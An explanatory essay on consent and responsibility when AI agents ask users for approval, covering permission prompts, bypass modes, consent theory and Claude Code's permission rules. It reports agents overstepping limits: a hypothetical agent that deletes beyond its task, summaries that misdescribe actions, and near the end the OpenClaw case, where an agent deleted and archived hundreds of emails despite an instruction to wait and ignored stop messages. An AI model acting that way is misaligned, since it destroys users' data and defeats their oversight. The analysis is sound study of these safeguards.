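# Consent and responsibility when AI agents ask users for approval or input

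## What agents ask of users, and what an answer can change

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text for a person to act on, an agent edits files, sends messages and moves data between services on its own. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so companies commonly build their agents to stop and ask the user before going on. The user may have to allow an action, supply information, or accept responsibility for whatever the agent does next. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such requests blur the line between using a system and overseeing it. The person who wanted a job done now also has to judge whether each step is safe.

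A language model can work with a file only by producing text that names a tool and its arguments. Other software reads that text and either runs the tool or declines to. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, the model reasons, the tools act, and a layer around the model, called the agentic harness, supplies the tools and manages the information the model receives. A tool call is one operation that the model requests from the harness, with its exact arguments. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, part of a standard for connecting agents to the programs in which people use them, allows for a pause so that the user can approve the call before it runs.

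Anthropic states that Claude Code, the harness around the model, enforces the permission rules and the model does not. Instructions to the model affect what it attempts, but not what the software allows. A user's approval is therefore first of all an input to that software.

### Three requests in one task

Suppose an employee of a small engineering firm asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent checks with her before most changes. Agents no longer always do this. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and users who want to be asked themselves have to choose Manual mode.

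The agent looks through the folder and proposes to delete a directory called "old_exports". The harness holds the command back and shows the user an approval request, a pause in which she can allow or refuse an action or a plan. A request like this one, about a single tool call, is a permission prompt. If she answers yes, the command runs and deletes the directory. Otherwise, the agent must stop or find a way to finish without deleting it. Many of Claude Code's prompts also let her say yes and not be asked again, which also approves later commands of the same kind. Approving a plan covers even more, because she lets the agent begin a series of steps before most of them exist as exact commands.

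The agent then tries to move the remaining archive to the firm's storage server, which requires a password. Asking the user for it is a request for data. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside programs offer tools to agents, has a structured form for such requests, called elicitation. The July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol (2026), allows these programs to request information from the user while they handle a call. The November 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), forbids them to collect passwords through an ordinary form and requires them to send the user to a web address instead.

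Her answer to the password request widens what the agent can reach without approving any particular act. Once she has logged in, this transfer can go through, and so can others she has not thought of, for as long as the login lasts. If she refuses, the archive stays where it is. The Agent Client Protocol, which has one type of message for permission and another for data, distinguishes declining from closing the window without choosing. Under the protocol, a user's acceptance of a link means only that she agreed to open it, not that she completed the login.

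After a dozen more prompts, the agent offers to stop asking if she accepts the risk. Claude Code makes a similar offer, but at the start of a session rather than during a task. When users first enable the mode that skips permission checks, they see a warning dialog. According to Anthropic, they must accept responsibility in this dialog for actions taken without those checks. The program exits if they decline. If they accept, it saves their answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

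That click stores a setting but doesn't change any files. The next deletion will run without a question, although Claude Code still asks before a few, such as the removal of the whole home directory. The setting also shows that she took responsibility for the deletion in advance.

### What a yes may do

People say "yes" for several purposes and usually don't need to specify which. The purpose matters with an agent, because the software treats every yes the same way.

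A user's yes may give permission. Deleting her files wrongs her if she hasn't agreed to it but not if she has, even though the command is the same. Her yes removes the complaint she would otherwise have, but not anyone else's. To do this, it must be valid consent, which roughly requires that she understood what she was agreeing to, meant to agree and was free to refuse.

An answer may also *instruct* the agent to do something, whereas permission leaves it free not to act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Suppose the employee has set a rule that allows deletions anywhere in the folder. An agent that then empties the whole folder has broken no rule, but it has plainly not done what she wanted. An action that goes beyond the task the user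 gave is overreach, and a permission system that checks only whether an action is allowed cannot detect it.

An answer also changes the record. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) argue that approving a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, records that a party with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. They add that this was true long before agents existed. Similarly, an entry for "old_exports" in a harness's log is good evidence that someone pressed a key but rather poor evidence of what she believed was in the directory.

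Finally, a user's approval may be used to *assign blame*. When files turn out to be missing, someone can check the log and see who approved the action. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that agreeing to a product's terms transfers responsibility for safe use to the user and leaves the provider responsible for little more than serious bugs. This is one author's position, and it conflates liability with fault. Two parties can agree on who will bear a loss, but their agreement doesn't determine whether either of them was careless.

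A click or keystroke can register as approval even when the user has permitted nothing. Suppose the prompt for "old_exports" appears while the employee is typing in another window, and her next press of Enter approves it. The command runs and the log records an approval. She did not permit the deletion, because she did not know she was being asked, but she may well be blamed for it anyway. The Agent Client Protocol also lets the user's program answer permission requests automatically from her settings, so the agent can receive an "allow" without any keystroke, even though no one considered this directory. Whether her earlier setting permits the new deletion depends on what she meant it to cover.

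A user's permission can be real and still excuse very little. Suppose a user knows exactly what the directory "old_exports" contains and approves an agent's request to delete it, but a defect in the deletion tool removes the neighbouring directory too. She consented only to losing "old_exports", so her approval does not excuse whoever shipped the tool for the loss of the other directory.

The agent's offer to stop asking for approval is nearly the reverse case. When the user accepts it, she does not instruct the agent to delete anything in particular. She does take on responsibility, or at least the offer is worded to have that effect. It is much less clear that she has permitted each later act, since she could not have described any of them when she accepted.

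The directory may not belong to the user. If a colleague keeps the only copies of his drawings in it, her approval still instructs the agent and leaves a record, but it doesn't remove his complaint, because she had no power to waive it.

### What "responsible" means

Calling the employee "responsible" for the lost drawings could mean at least four things, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems.

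*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's proposal, a harness that runs whatever the user approves, the employee's yes and the lack of a backup together suffice for the loss of the drawings. Without her yes, the other conditions would not suffice, so her yes is a cause. The proposal and the lack of a backup are causes by the same test. Showing that she is causally responsible doesn't establish much, because an outcome can have many causes.

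*Moral responsibility* requires more, and Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person if she was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and was not acting in ignorance but could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. She is accountable for it, meaning she deserves blame, if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others can expect. The employee could have pressed no, so she seems to have had control. But if the prompt showed only a directory name and she had no reason to suspect that drawings were inside, she was a cause of their loss and it would be unfair to blame her. Observers may blame her anyway, which puts her in a moral crumple zone, the position of a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails.

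*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, and is mostly forward-looking. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with her other duties. A permission prompt makes the employee a checker, a role she did not have when she typed her request. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should oversee agents jointly, and that users now carry almost all of the burden.

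The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that role responsibility, at least in public institutions, rests on authority and power rather than on mental or physical capacity. If this also applies to firms, whether an employee is the right person to approve a deletion depends on what her employer has put in her charge. An agent's prompt does not give her that authority, though it is easy to answer as if it did.

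*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In common law systems, Porter and colleagues explain, most crimes require both the prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention or recklessness. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. A contract, with rare exceptions, binds only the parties to it. So if the employee accepts the risk in a product's terms, she may settle matters between herself and the company, but her colleague, who signed nothing, keeps whatever claim he had.

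Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same scheme, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The usual case is an employer, which is liable for harm caused by an employee's negligence because the employee was doing its work. The two statements are compatible if the party that causes the harm can be different from the party that is liable for it.

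### Who is involved

Most of the parties involved do not appear in the prompt, which shows only an agent and a user. A *model developer* trained the language model that proposed the deletion. A *product company* wrote the harness, chose what the prompt displays and drafted the terms of use. The developer and the product company are sometimes the same firm, as with Anthropic, which makes both the model Claude and Claude Code. A *tool provider* runs the connection to the storage server and receives the password or the login that follows from it. The *employer* owns the folder and may also control what the employee is asked. For example, Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators block the mode that skips permission checks, in which case the employee never gets the chance to accept responsibility for using that mode.

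Some people affected by an agent's actions have never dealt with it, such as the colleague with the drawings or a customer whose personal details are in an old export. Nobody asked them for approval, and the user's approval does not stand in for theirs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the problem of such bystanders and leaves open whose consent should govern the effects on them.

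The agent is missing from this list because it cannot carry blame. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have tasks and can be a cause, but they deny that it can have moral or legal duties, because no legal system recognises it as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* does give the agent the ultimate responsibility for shielding the user from harm, but it treats the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. On either account, the people and companies behind the agent are the ones to hold responsible.

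Any approval given to an agent raises two separate questions: when it shifts responsibility onto the person who gave it, and when it counts as consent. The employee may knowingly consent to the deletion of her own files without being to blame for what a defective tool then does to someone else's. She may also click through a warning she has not understood and have to bear the loss under the terms, even though she consented to nothing.

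## What makes a yes count as consent

Consent changes what one person may do to another. In *The moral magic of consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compares consenting, which creates a right for someone else, with promising, which creates an obligation for oneself. In her review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, she writes that a host's invitation turns a trespasser into a dinner guest, and the players' consent turns a series of batteries into a football game. The employee whose agent proposes to delete "old_exports" has this power over her own files.

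Philosophers disagree about what consent does. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts. On two of them, consent only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, consent removes the obligation not to do the act, so the act no longer wrongs her, though it may be objectionable for other reasons. A yes to a permission prompt is most naturally read as removing the obligation. Accepting responsibility for unchecked actions in a dialog looks more like giving up later complaints, since the dialog describes no particular act.

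Permission also has to be given to someone. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Tom Dougherty (2020) calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems have no duties, the employee's yes cannot release the agent from anything. It must instead release the people and companies behind the agent, chiefly the product company whose software carries out the deletion. Several conditions on valid consent are duties of whoever asks for it, so the company has those duties too, even when the model wrote the request.

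Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, asks whether consent is a state of mind or a communicative act. It favors the second answer, because it sounds odd to say that someone consented to an operation but told nobody. It adds, however, that most jurisdictions define legal consent by the state of mind. A harness can register only what a user does. If the employee wants the directory gone but doesn't say so, nothing happens. Accidentally pressing Enter triggers the deletion, even though it isn't consent under either theory.

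### Authorising an action and satisfying a rule

Most of the theory of consent comes from medicine. Consent requirements in medical research gained prominence as a reaction to abuses, including the Nazi experiments (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) argue that "informed consent" has since acquired two very different meanings.

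One sense of consent is autonomous authorisation, which a person gives when she authorises something intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Faden and Beauchamp say "substantial" because they reject the view that understanding must be perfect. They also insist that authorising is more than agreeing. A patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor ordered it merely submits, like a child who submits to a school principal's punishment. To authorise the treatment, he would have to use his own authority to give the doctor a right to act, take on some responsibility by doing so, and understand that he was doing both.

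That is a lot to ask of someone answering a permission prompt. An employee who says yes because the agent seems to know what it is doing has gone along with the deletion, but on this account she hasn't authorised it. She also hasn't authorised it if it never occurs to her that her answer makes her partly responsible.

The other meaning is institutional consent, a yes that satisfies an organisation's rules. Faden and Beauchamp show that a person can give either kind without the other. In one of their cases, a nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her twin sister after long thought and detailed discussion with the transplant team. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect, because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even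 if the patient did not.

A harness applies a rule like North Carolina's, but with even less justification, because it doesn't test what a reasonable person would have understood. Such rules may still have value. Faden and Beauchamp propose that, other things being equal, one set of consent rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer answers that were not autonomous. They see no rational way to set a percentage that every acceptable set of rules must reach.

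A permission prompt can fail this test by treating a stray keystroke as consent to the deletion, or by still requiring a click after the employee has inspected the directory and typed "delete it, I've checked". Faden and Beauchamp also consider the burden of asking, and ask whether minimal-risk procedures need consent requirements at all. In medicine, they leave many routine, low-risk decisions to the physician. The same reasoning could let an agent rename its own temporary files without asking, but whoever relaxes the rules has to justify doing so.

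Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, but they accept that the underlying idea would fit someone who has an appliance repaired or hires a human agent. Dougherty also intends his central claims to hold outside medicine. So the theory can be tried on software, as long as one watches for differences between software and medicine.

### The conditions, applied to one deletion

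Faden and Beauchamp report wide agreement on five elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Comprehension is the most disputed, and the case of an unreadable command, discussed later, shows why.

**Disclosure.** Suppose the prompt gives the folder's name, "old_exports", and warns that some of the files may still be in use. In one version, nobody has looked inside. In another, the agent has listed the contents and found files changed that morning, but the prompt leaves this out. The employee understands the same thing in both versions, yet her yes seems much weaker in the second.

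Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, use the example of a drug trial. A researcher tells a volunteer about two risks and adds that there may be unknown ones. If nobody knows of a third risk, the volunteer's consent is valid. If the researcher knows of one and doesn't mention it, his consent is invalid, even though he has understood the same things. They conclude that disclosure is mainly meant to prevent the person asking for consent from illegitimately controlling the decision. That person must therefore disclose what they know, have reason to think is relevant, and could reasonably be expected to share.

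On Dougherty's account, consent is invalid when it results from a breach of a duty to help people decide. He thinks "control" is the wrong diagnosis for many failures. A researcher who hands out no information sheets because she believes nobody reads them has neglected this duty, but she isn't controlling anyone. Dougherty's account seems to suit software better, because a designer may have shortened a prompt only to make it fit a small window. But on this account, if the employee would have said yes anyway, her consent is still valid even though the company was negligent.

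Dougherty limits the duty to disclose to what the asker can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher giving a radium enema could have warned of radiation in 2000 but not in 1900. With an agent, the relevant fact may be in the text the model is working from even though no one at the company has read it. It would be strange to excuse the company for that reason, since it can build the harness to display that text.

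Faden and Beauchamp point out that a person who already knows the facts, such as a physician undergoing a procedure she performs herself, needs no disclosure. If the employee created "old_exports" last week and remembers what she put there, the request for approval only needs to name it.

**Voluntariness.** She must be able to refuse, and refusing should do her little harm. On an approach Dougherty calls popular, a proposal is coercive if rejecting it leaves a person below a certain baseline. If the agent asks before it has changed anything, refusing leaves her with the same untidy folder she had before. But if it has already moved half the files and asks for the deletion as the only way to finish, refusing leaves her with a broken folder, and the agent's own work has made refusal worse for her. Dougherty also holds that a third party's threat can invalidate consent even when the person asking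 cannot prevent it. Her manager's ordinary deadline is hardly a threat of that kind, though an order to approve whatever the agent proposes would leave her with nothing to decide.

**Competence.** Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a task, so it always depends on the task and the time, and it comes in degrees. An experienced surgeon is more competent to consent to surgery than a frightened young soldier. The employee may be an excellent judge of which drawings the firm still needs but a poor judge of a command that changes access rights on a server. Her judgment may also be worse at midnight than at ten in the morning.

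The person asking can also impair the other person's competence to consent. Dougherty imagines a physician who sedates a patient to calm him, which also makes him less concerned about risks, and then gets his agreement to an operation. That agreement is invalid because the physician is relying on judgement that he himself impaired. A similar objection would apply to a product that prompts users so often that they stop reading, if repeated prompts do have that effect.

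**Specificity.** The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that people consent to an act as described, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to whatever the description implies. Some parents at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill says the parents were right, as a point of logic, that they had not consented to the removal of organs. Similarly, an employee who approves "remove old exports" has not consented to the loss of a current price list that someone saved in the same directory as the exports.

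Longer descriptions don't solve the problem. O'Neill notes that one can always add detail, and that people faced with too many items start to treat consent as box-ticking. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Neil Manson and O'Neill likewise hold that consent can be neither fully specific nor fully explicit. Silence doesn't establish consent either. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill warns that people who don't object may not have noticed what is going on, or may fear the consequences of objecting. If an agent announced a deletion and went ahead after ten seconds unless stopped, it would have no evidence that a user who had stepped away consented.

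**Withdrawal.** O'Neill wants people to be able to withdraw consent where possible, and to know that they can. A patient can refuse further chemotherapy but can't undo an appendectomy. The prompt should make clear whether the employee is approving moving "old_exports" to a recycle bin, which she can undo, or deleting it permanently. If she also chose not to be asked again, she should be able to find that setting and reverse it. Reversing it will stop later deletions but won't restore any files.

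*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, applies similar ideas to online services. It describes three ways consent goes wrong: people agree unwittingly, under coercion, or without the capacity to agree. It also argues that consent works best when requests are infrequent, the possible harm is easy to imagine, and people have a reason to take each choice seriously. A single request to delete a directory meets this standard reasonably well, because most people can picture losing their files. The thirteenth request in an afternoon meets it less well, even if it is perfectly worded. Whether a yes counts as consent therefore depends on how often the user is asked, as well as on the conditions for each individual answer.

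### A command the user cannot read

Suppose the next prompt shows only a long line of shell code that selects files by pattern and deletes them. The employee, a pump designer, can't read the code. She says yes because the earlier commands caused no trouble.

For Faden and Beauchamp, the employee's approval is not an autonomous authorisation, because she lacks substantial understanding. It could become one if a colleague explained the command to her, since on their account understanding can come from any source. O'Neill's argument leads to a similar result, because the employee has consented to something like "run the next command", which describes almost nothing the command does. If the prompt added "deletes exports older than a year", her consent would cover deleting those exports, but not anything else that the same line of code removed.

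O'Neill values consent because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. She does not base consent requirements on autonomy, a notion she finds too unclear to support them. She proposes offering people a limited amount of accurate information, easy access to more, and the ability to rescind a yes. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of autonomy but calls her solution inadequate. Software adds another difficulty, because access to more detail protects a person from deception only if she can use the detail. When a short summary expands to show the raw command, a programmer can check the summary against the command, but the pump designer has to trust the summary.

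Millum and Bromwich require considerably less understanding. A person must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. They start from studies showing that participants in clinical trials often misunderstand what they have joined. In one study of American cancer patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under test had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Millum and Bromwich think it can still be permissible to enrol willing people who haven't understood everything the researchers were required to tell them. Likewise, the employee wouldn't need to understand the code's syntax if she could read an accurate sentence about which files would be deleted. But if she sees only the command, she doesn't meet even their requirements, because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to.

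Dougherty agrees that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, but he thinks a valid yes also requires a grasp of the main risks, benefits and alternatives. He argues from the case of a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic who shares no language with the refugee offers by gestures to pull him out. Pulling him out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would allow a safe rescue, but with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. A third option would crush his foot. The refugee knows none of this and gives a thumbs-up. The medic has withheld nothing he could have communicated, and the refugee knows that he is agreeing to be moved. The thumbs-up seems to meet Millum and Bromwich's three conditions, but Dougherty denies that it is valid consent.

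Dougherty seems right about the risk of paralysis. If he is, an honest prompt isn't always enough, and neither is knowing only that files will disappear. An employee who doesn't realise that the deletion is permanent, or that the agent could archive the files instead, is in a similar position to the refugee. Dougherty adds that refusing requires less understanding than consenting. A thumbs-down from the refugee would still count, and an agent should not run an unreadable command if the employee says no, even if she can't say what is wrong with it.

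Dougherty holds that the medic must act in the refugee's best interests, because valid consent is impossible in the shelter and delay is dangerous. That justification usually doesn't extend to running the command, because the folder can wait. The product company also shares a language with its user, so it has little excuse for showing her only code.

Users also have duties. If the prompt offers a clear explanation and the employee chooses to skip it, Dougherty would hold her responsible for her ignorance, as he does people who tick a box saying they have read terms of reasonable length. A person who tries and fails to understand some detail may also knowingly accept the risk of going ahead without understanding it. He doesn't extend this to a person who fails to understand that the main risks exist, roughly how large they are, or what the alternatives are.

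Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer reject the demand for substantial understanding altogether. Their *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) makes four complaints against the autonomy model of consent to clinical research:

- It pays too little attention to risk and benefit when it decides what counts as valid.
- It prevents people from joining a study with limited understanding, even when joining would probably suit their preferences and do them good, or at least no harm.
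- It gives investigators no fair notice of when they may rely on a yes.
- It threatens reasonable limits on what investigators must do to ensure understanding.

They propose to judge consent by the fairness of the transaction instead. In an appreciation published by the research-ethics association PRIM&R, the writer calls the paper brilliant but is not sure she agrees with it. She reads it as no longer requiring comprehension for valid consent.

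All four complaints have counterparts in software. If only people who can read shell commands could consent to them, the pump designer would lose a tool that mostly serves her well. A company also needs a way to know when it may act on a click. On a fair-transaction view, the designer's yes to a command she couldn't read could be valid if the company had dealt with her honestly, had taken reasonable steps to inform her and had not exposed her to a bad bargain.

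However, an ethics committee usually reviews a study's risks before anyone asks a volunteer to join. An AI agent may ask a user to approve a command that a model wrote a second ago and nobody has checked. Without an independent review, a fairness standard for agents relies heavily on the company that profits from the user's yes.

Which view is more convincing probably depends on the stakes. Miller and Wertheimer seem right that insisting on understanding protects nobody when a command clears a cache the program can rebuild. But Dougherty's requirement is much harder to give up when a command destroys the only copies of a year's work. Miller and Wertheimer's own emphasis on risk also suggests that the stakes matter.

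### Risks and blanket permission

People rarely know for certain what will happen when they approve something. The employee may know that "old_exports" could contain something useful and decide that a clean folder is worth the risk of losing it. She is consenting to a risk, and her consent can be valid even though she doesn't want the loss. Millum and Bromwich accept consent to risks that nobody has identified, as long as the asker says there may be some and doesn't withhold any information.

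Dougherty considers the objection that a novice diver who doesn't know that water pressure rises with depth can hardly accept the dangers of pressure. He replies that people can know that there is a risk, and roughly how likely and how bad it is, without understanding its nature. Warnings can be judged by this standard. "This may delete files that have no backup" gives the employee an idea of how bad things could get. "The agent may make mistakes" doesn't, because the mistake could be anything from a misspelt file name to an erased disk.

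A user who approves an action accepts the risk only as it was described to her, and only if the action is carried out with ordinary care. Faden and Beauchamp say that responsibility may pass to the person who authorises an action only if the other party isn't negligent.

Blanket consent covers a whole class of actions in advance. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make every decision about his treatment. O'Neill also accepts general consent for some purposes, such as later research on anonymised data. So a user who tells an agent to delete whatever it needs to can give real permission, though it is hard to say how far that permission extends.

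In one of Dougherty's cases, Taylor asks Cameron whether he may surprise her by doing something to her unannounced, and she agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, she can reasonably complain that she never agreed to that. Dougherty tentatively suggests that this is because her consent covered only the kinds of surprise she implicitly had in mind. The suggestion is tentative because it is less clear what to say about a harmless surprise that she could not have imagined.

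By the same reasoning, an employee who chooses not to be asked again about deletions in the project folder has consented only to the kind of deletion she had in mind, perhaps of exports and temporary files. The software's rule allows the agent to delete anything in the folder, including a contract someone put there by mistake. If the agent deletes the contract, it follows the rule but exceeds her consent. Such cases become more likely the longer a blanket permission lasts and the more the folder changes, so it is especially important that she can withdraw it.

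### Other people's files

The employee cannot consent to the loss of her colleague's drawings, however well she understands what she is approving. Faden and Beauchamp say that a person who authorises an act uses whatever right, power or control she has in the situation. Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving rights. On both accounts, a person can give permission only for what is hers.

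He could have asked her to decide for him, and institutional rules commonly recognise authorised representatives. If the firm owns the drawings, it could also have put her in charge of them, and she would then be approving on the firm's behalf rather than in her own right. Either arrangement has to exist before the prompt appears, and access to the folder doesn't create one.

Consent can justify an agent's effects on a bystander only if it comes from the bystander or someone entitled to act for him. But consent isn't always necessary. O'Neill observes that doctors routinely record patients' family histories without asking the relatives, and that medicine would be impractical if they had to ask. An agent that reads a colleague's name in a shared calendar may be acceptable for similar reasons. Anyone defending it should then cite those reasons, such as common practice or the absence of harm,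 rather than the user's yes.

### Conditions for a valid yes

The following conditions describe a user's consent to an agent's action. Philosophers disagree most about the third condition, which could be relaxed on a fair-transaction view when little is at stake.

1. The user knew that she was being asked and meant to say yes.
2. The request described the action accurately and left out no important fact that the company could reasonably have shown her.
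3. She grasped what kind of action it was, its main risks and the alternatives, or she skipped an explanation that she could have followed.
4. She could refuse without ending up worse off than before the agent began.
5. She was able to judge this kind of request at that moment, and earlier requests had not worn down her attention.
6. What the agent then did fell within what she had approved, including any class of actions she had in mind.
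7. She could withdraw her permission, or knew that the action was irreversible.
8. The files, data or money at stake were hers, or someone entitled to do so had put them in her charge.

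## How an approval request arises and what the answer does

Whether the employee knows what she is approving depends partly on the harness, which determines whether to ask her, assembles the prompt and acts on her answer.

### From proposal to prompt

The process starts when the model produces a tool call, here the name of the shell tool and a command that deletes "old_exports". Claude Code checks the call against three kinds of rules. Deny rules block a call, ask rules send it to the user, and allow rules let it run. Anthropic states that the software tries them in that order and acts on the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. So if the firm denies every command of a cloud storage tool, a rule that allows listing the stored files has no effect. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally prompts the user before running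 a shell command that changes something.

A deny rule for a whole tool takes effect even earlier, removing the tool from what the model receives so that the model can't call it. A deny rule for certain commands leaves the tool available and blocks those commands when the model tries them. Organisations can also add hooks, which are programs that run before the approval prompt and can deny a call, force a prompt or skip one. A hook's approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

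Many calls never reach the user. Claude Code recognises a set of read-only commands, such as those that list a directory or print a file, and generally runs them without asking. A line that joins several commands runs without a prompt only if each command could do so on its own. Commands that the software can't fully parse go to the user, as do all commands longer than 10,000 characters. This default is cautious, but it leaves the pump designer to judge the commands that were too complicated for the software to analyse.

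Other products divide the work differently. In Agno, a framework for building agents, the developer marks individual tools as needing confirmation. According to Agno's *User Confirmation*, the agent pauses before calling such a tool and waits for someone to approve or reject the call. Marking a general shell tool this way would trigger a prompt for listing files as well as for deleting them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines approval modes and fixed policies with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent can reach.

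### Who writes the question

Anthropic's example of an approval prompt contains the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a widely used shell), the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test", a statement that the command requires approval, and a list of possible answers. The software supplies the heading, the statement and the answers, while the model writes the command. The description presumably comes from the model too, since it explains the command's purpose in ordinary English. If so, the same model proposes the action and describes it to the person asked to approve it.

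Some prompts have no description, such as one from another framework shown in Classmethod's *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents*. The prompt includes the tool's name, "delete_file", a notice that the tool requires human approval, and the tool's input. It doesn't explain why the agent is trying to delete the file, but it also has no summary that could mislead the user.

An agent's summary of its actions is sometimes wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people carried out five tasks with existing agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. In a travel task, the agent listed "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. These lists recorded finished steps. The same fault in a permission prompt would be worse, because the user would consent to the action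 described and the software would run a different one.

### What yes and no do

On most prompts, Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to her answer. The comment's effect depends on whether she answers yes or no.

| Answer | The action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs | The model receives the result |
| Yes, with a comment | Runs | The model receives the result and then the comment |
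| No | Does not run | The agent stops its turn, if the prompt came from the main conversation |
| No, with a comment | Does not run | The model receives the comment as the reason and continues |

If the employee answers yes to the deletion of "old_exports" and adds "but keep the price list", Claude Code deletes the whole directory, including the price list, and then passes on her comment. Her answer works as an unconditional yes, though between two people it would not permit anyone to throw the price list away. To make her condition count, she has to choose no and put the condition in the comment, so that the model can propose a narrower command, but the labels give her little reason to expect this.

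Before version 2.1.235, if a user pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt, the software approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, even if it expressed a reservation about the action.

A refusal covers only one call. If the employee says no and explains why, the model continues and may propose another way to get the same result, such as deleting the files one by one. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* faced this problem, and the paper recommends that tools distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. In Claude Code, she can write "leave the old exports alone" in her comment, but this only instructs the model. She can also add a deny rule, which the software enforces, but rules for shell commands match the command's text. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation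 written another way. A sandbox comes closer to what she wants because it can protect the files themselves, whatever command the model writes.

### Matching the approval to the action

An approval should let only the approved action run, but even a careful comparison of commands doesn't guarantee that, because files can move after the employee answers and before the action runs. For example, the employee might approve an edit to a path that runs through a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that leads to a file stored elsewhere. If another program then redirects the link, the same path leads to a different file. Claude Code therefore checks again, when a tool opens the file, that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

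A command's text also may not show everything the command will do. In a shell, an asterisk stands for matching file names, which the shell fills in just before the command runs. The program "find", which searches for files, has an option called "-delete" that deletes the files it finds. If the folder contained a file named "-delete", an asterisk in the wrong place could add that option to a search. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running such commands, although it treats an ordinary search as harmless. The user sees a search command with an asterisk and has to know why it might be dangerous.

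Finally, the command that deletes "old_exports" names a directory, not the files inside it. A colleague may save a drawing there after the prompt appears but before the employee answers. If the employee then approves, the command that runs is exactly the one she approved, but it deletes a file that did not exist when the software asked her. A harness could guard against this by listing the files when it builds the prompt and asking again if the list has changed. The employee would then be approving the loss of particular files, which is much closer to what people mean when they consent to a deletion.

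### An instruction to ask is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. As Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* recounts, she also told it not to act until she said so. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. She sent it several messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

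The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session, and that the compressed version no longer contained her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that everything an agent reads takes up the same limited space as the conversation. Enough emails can therefore displace the instruction that was meant to protect them.

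When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the instruction. The agent also wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to get explicit approval in future. Such a file survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware, so the model is less likely to lose the rule, but it can still fail to follow it.

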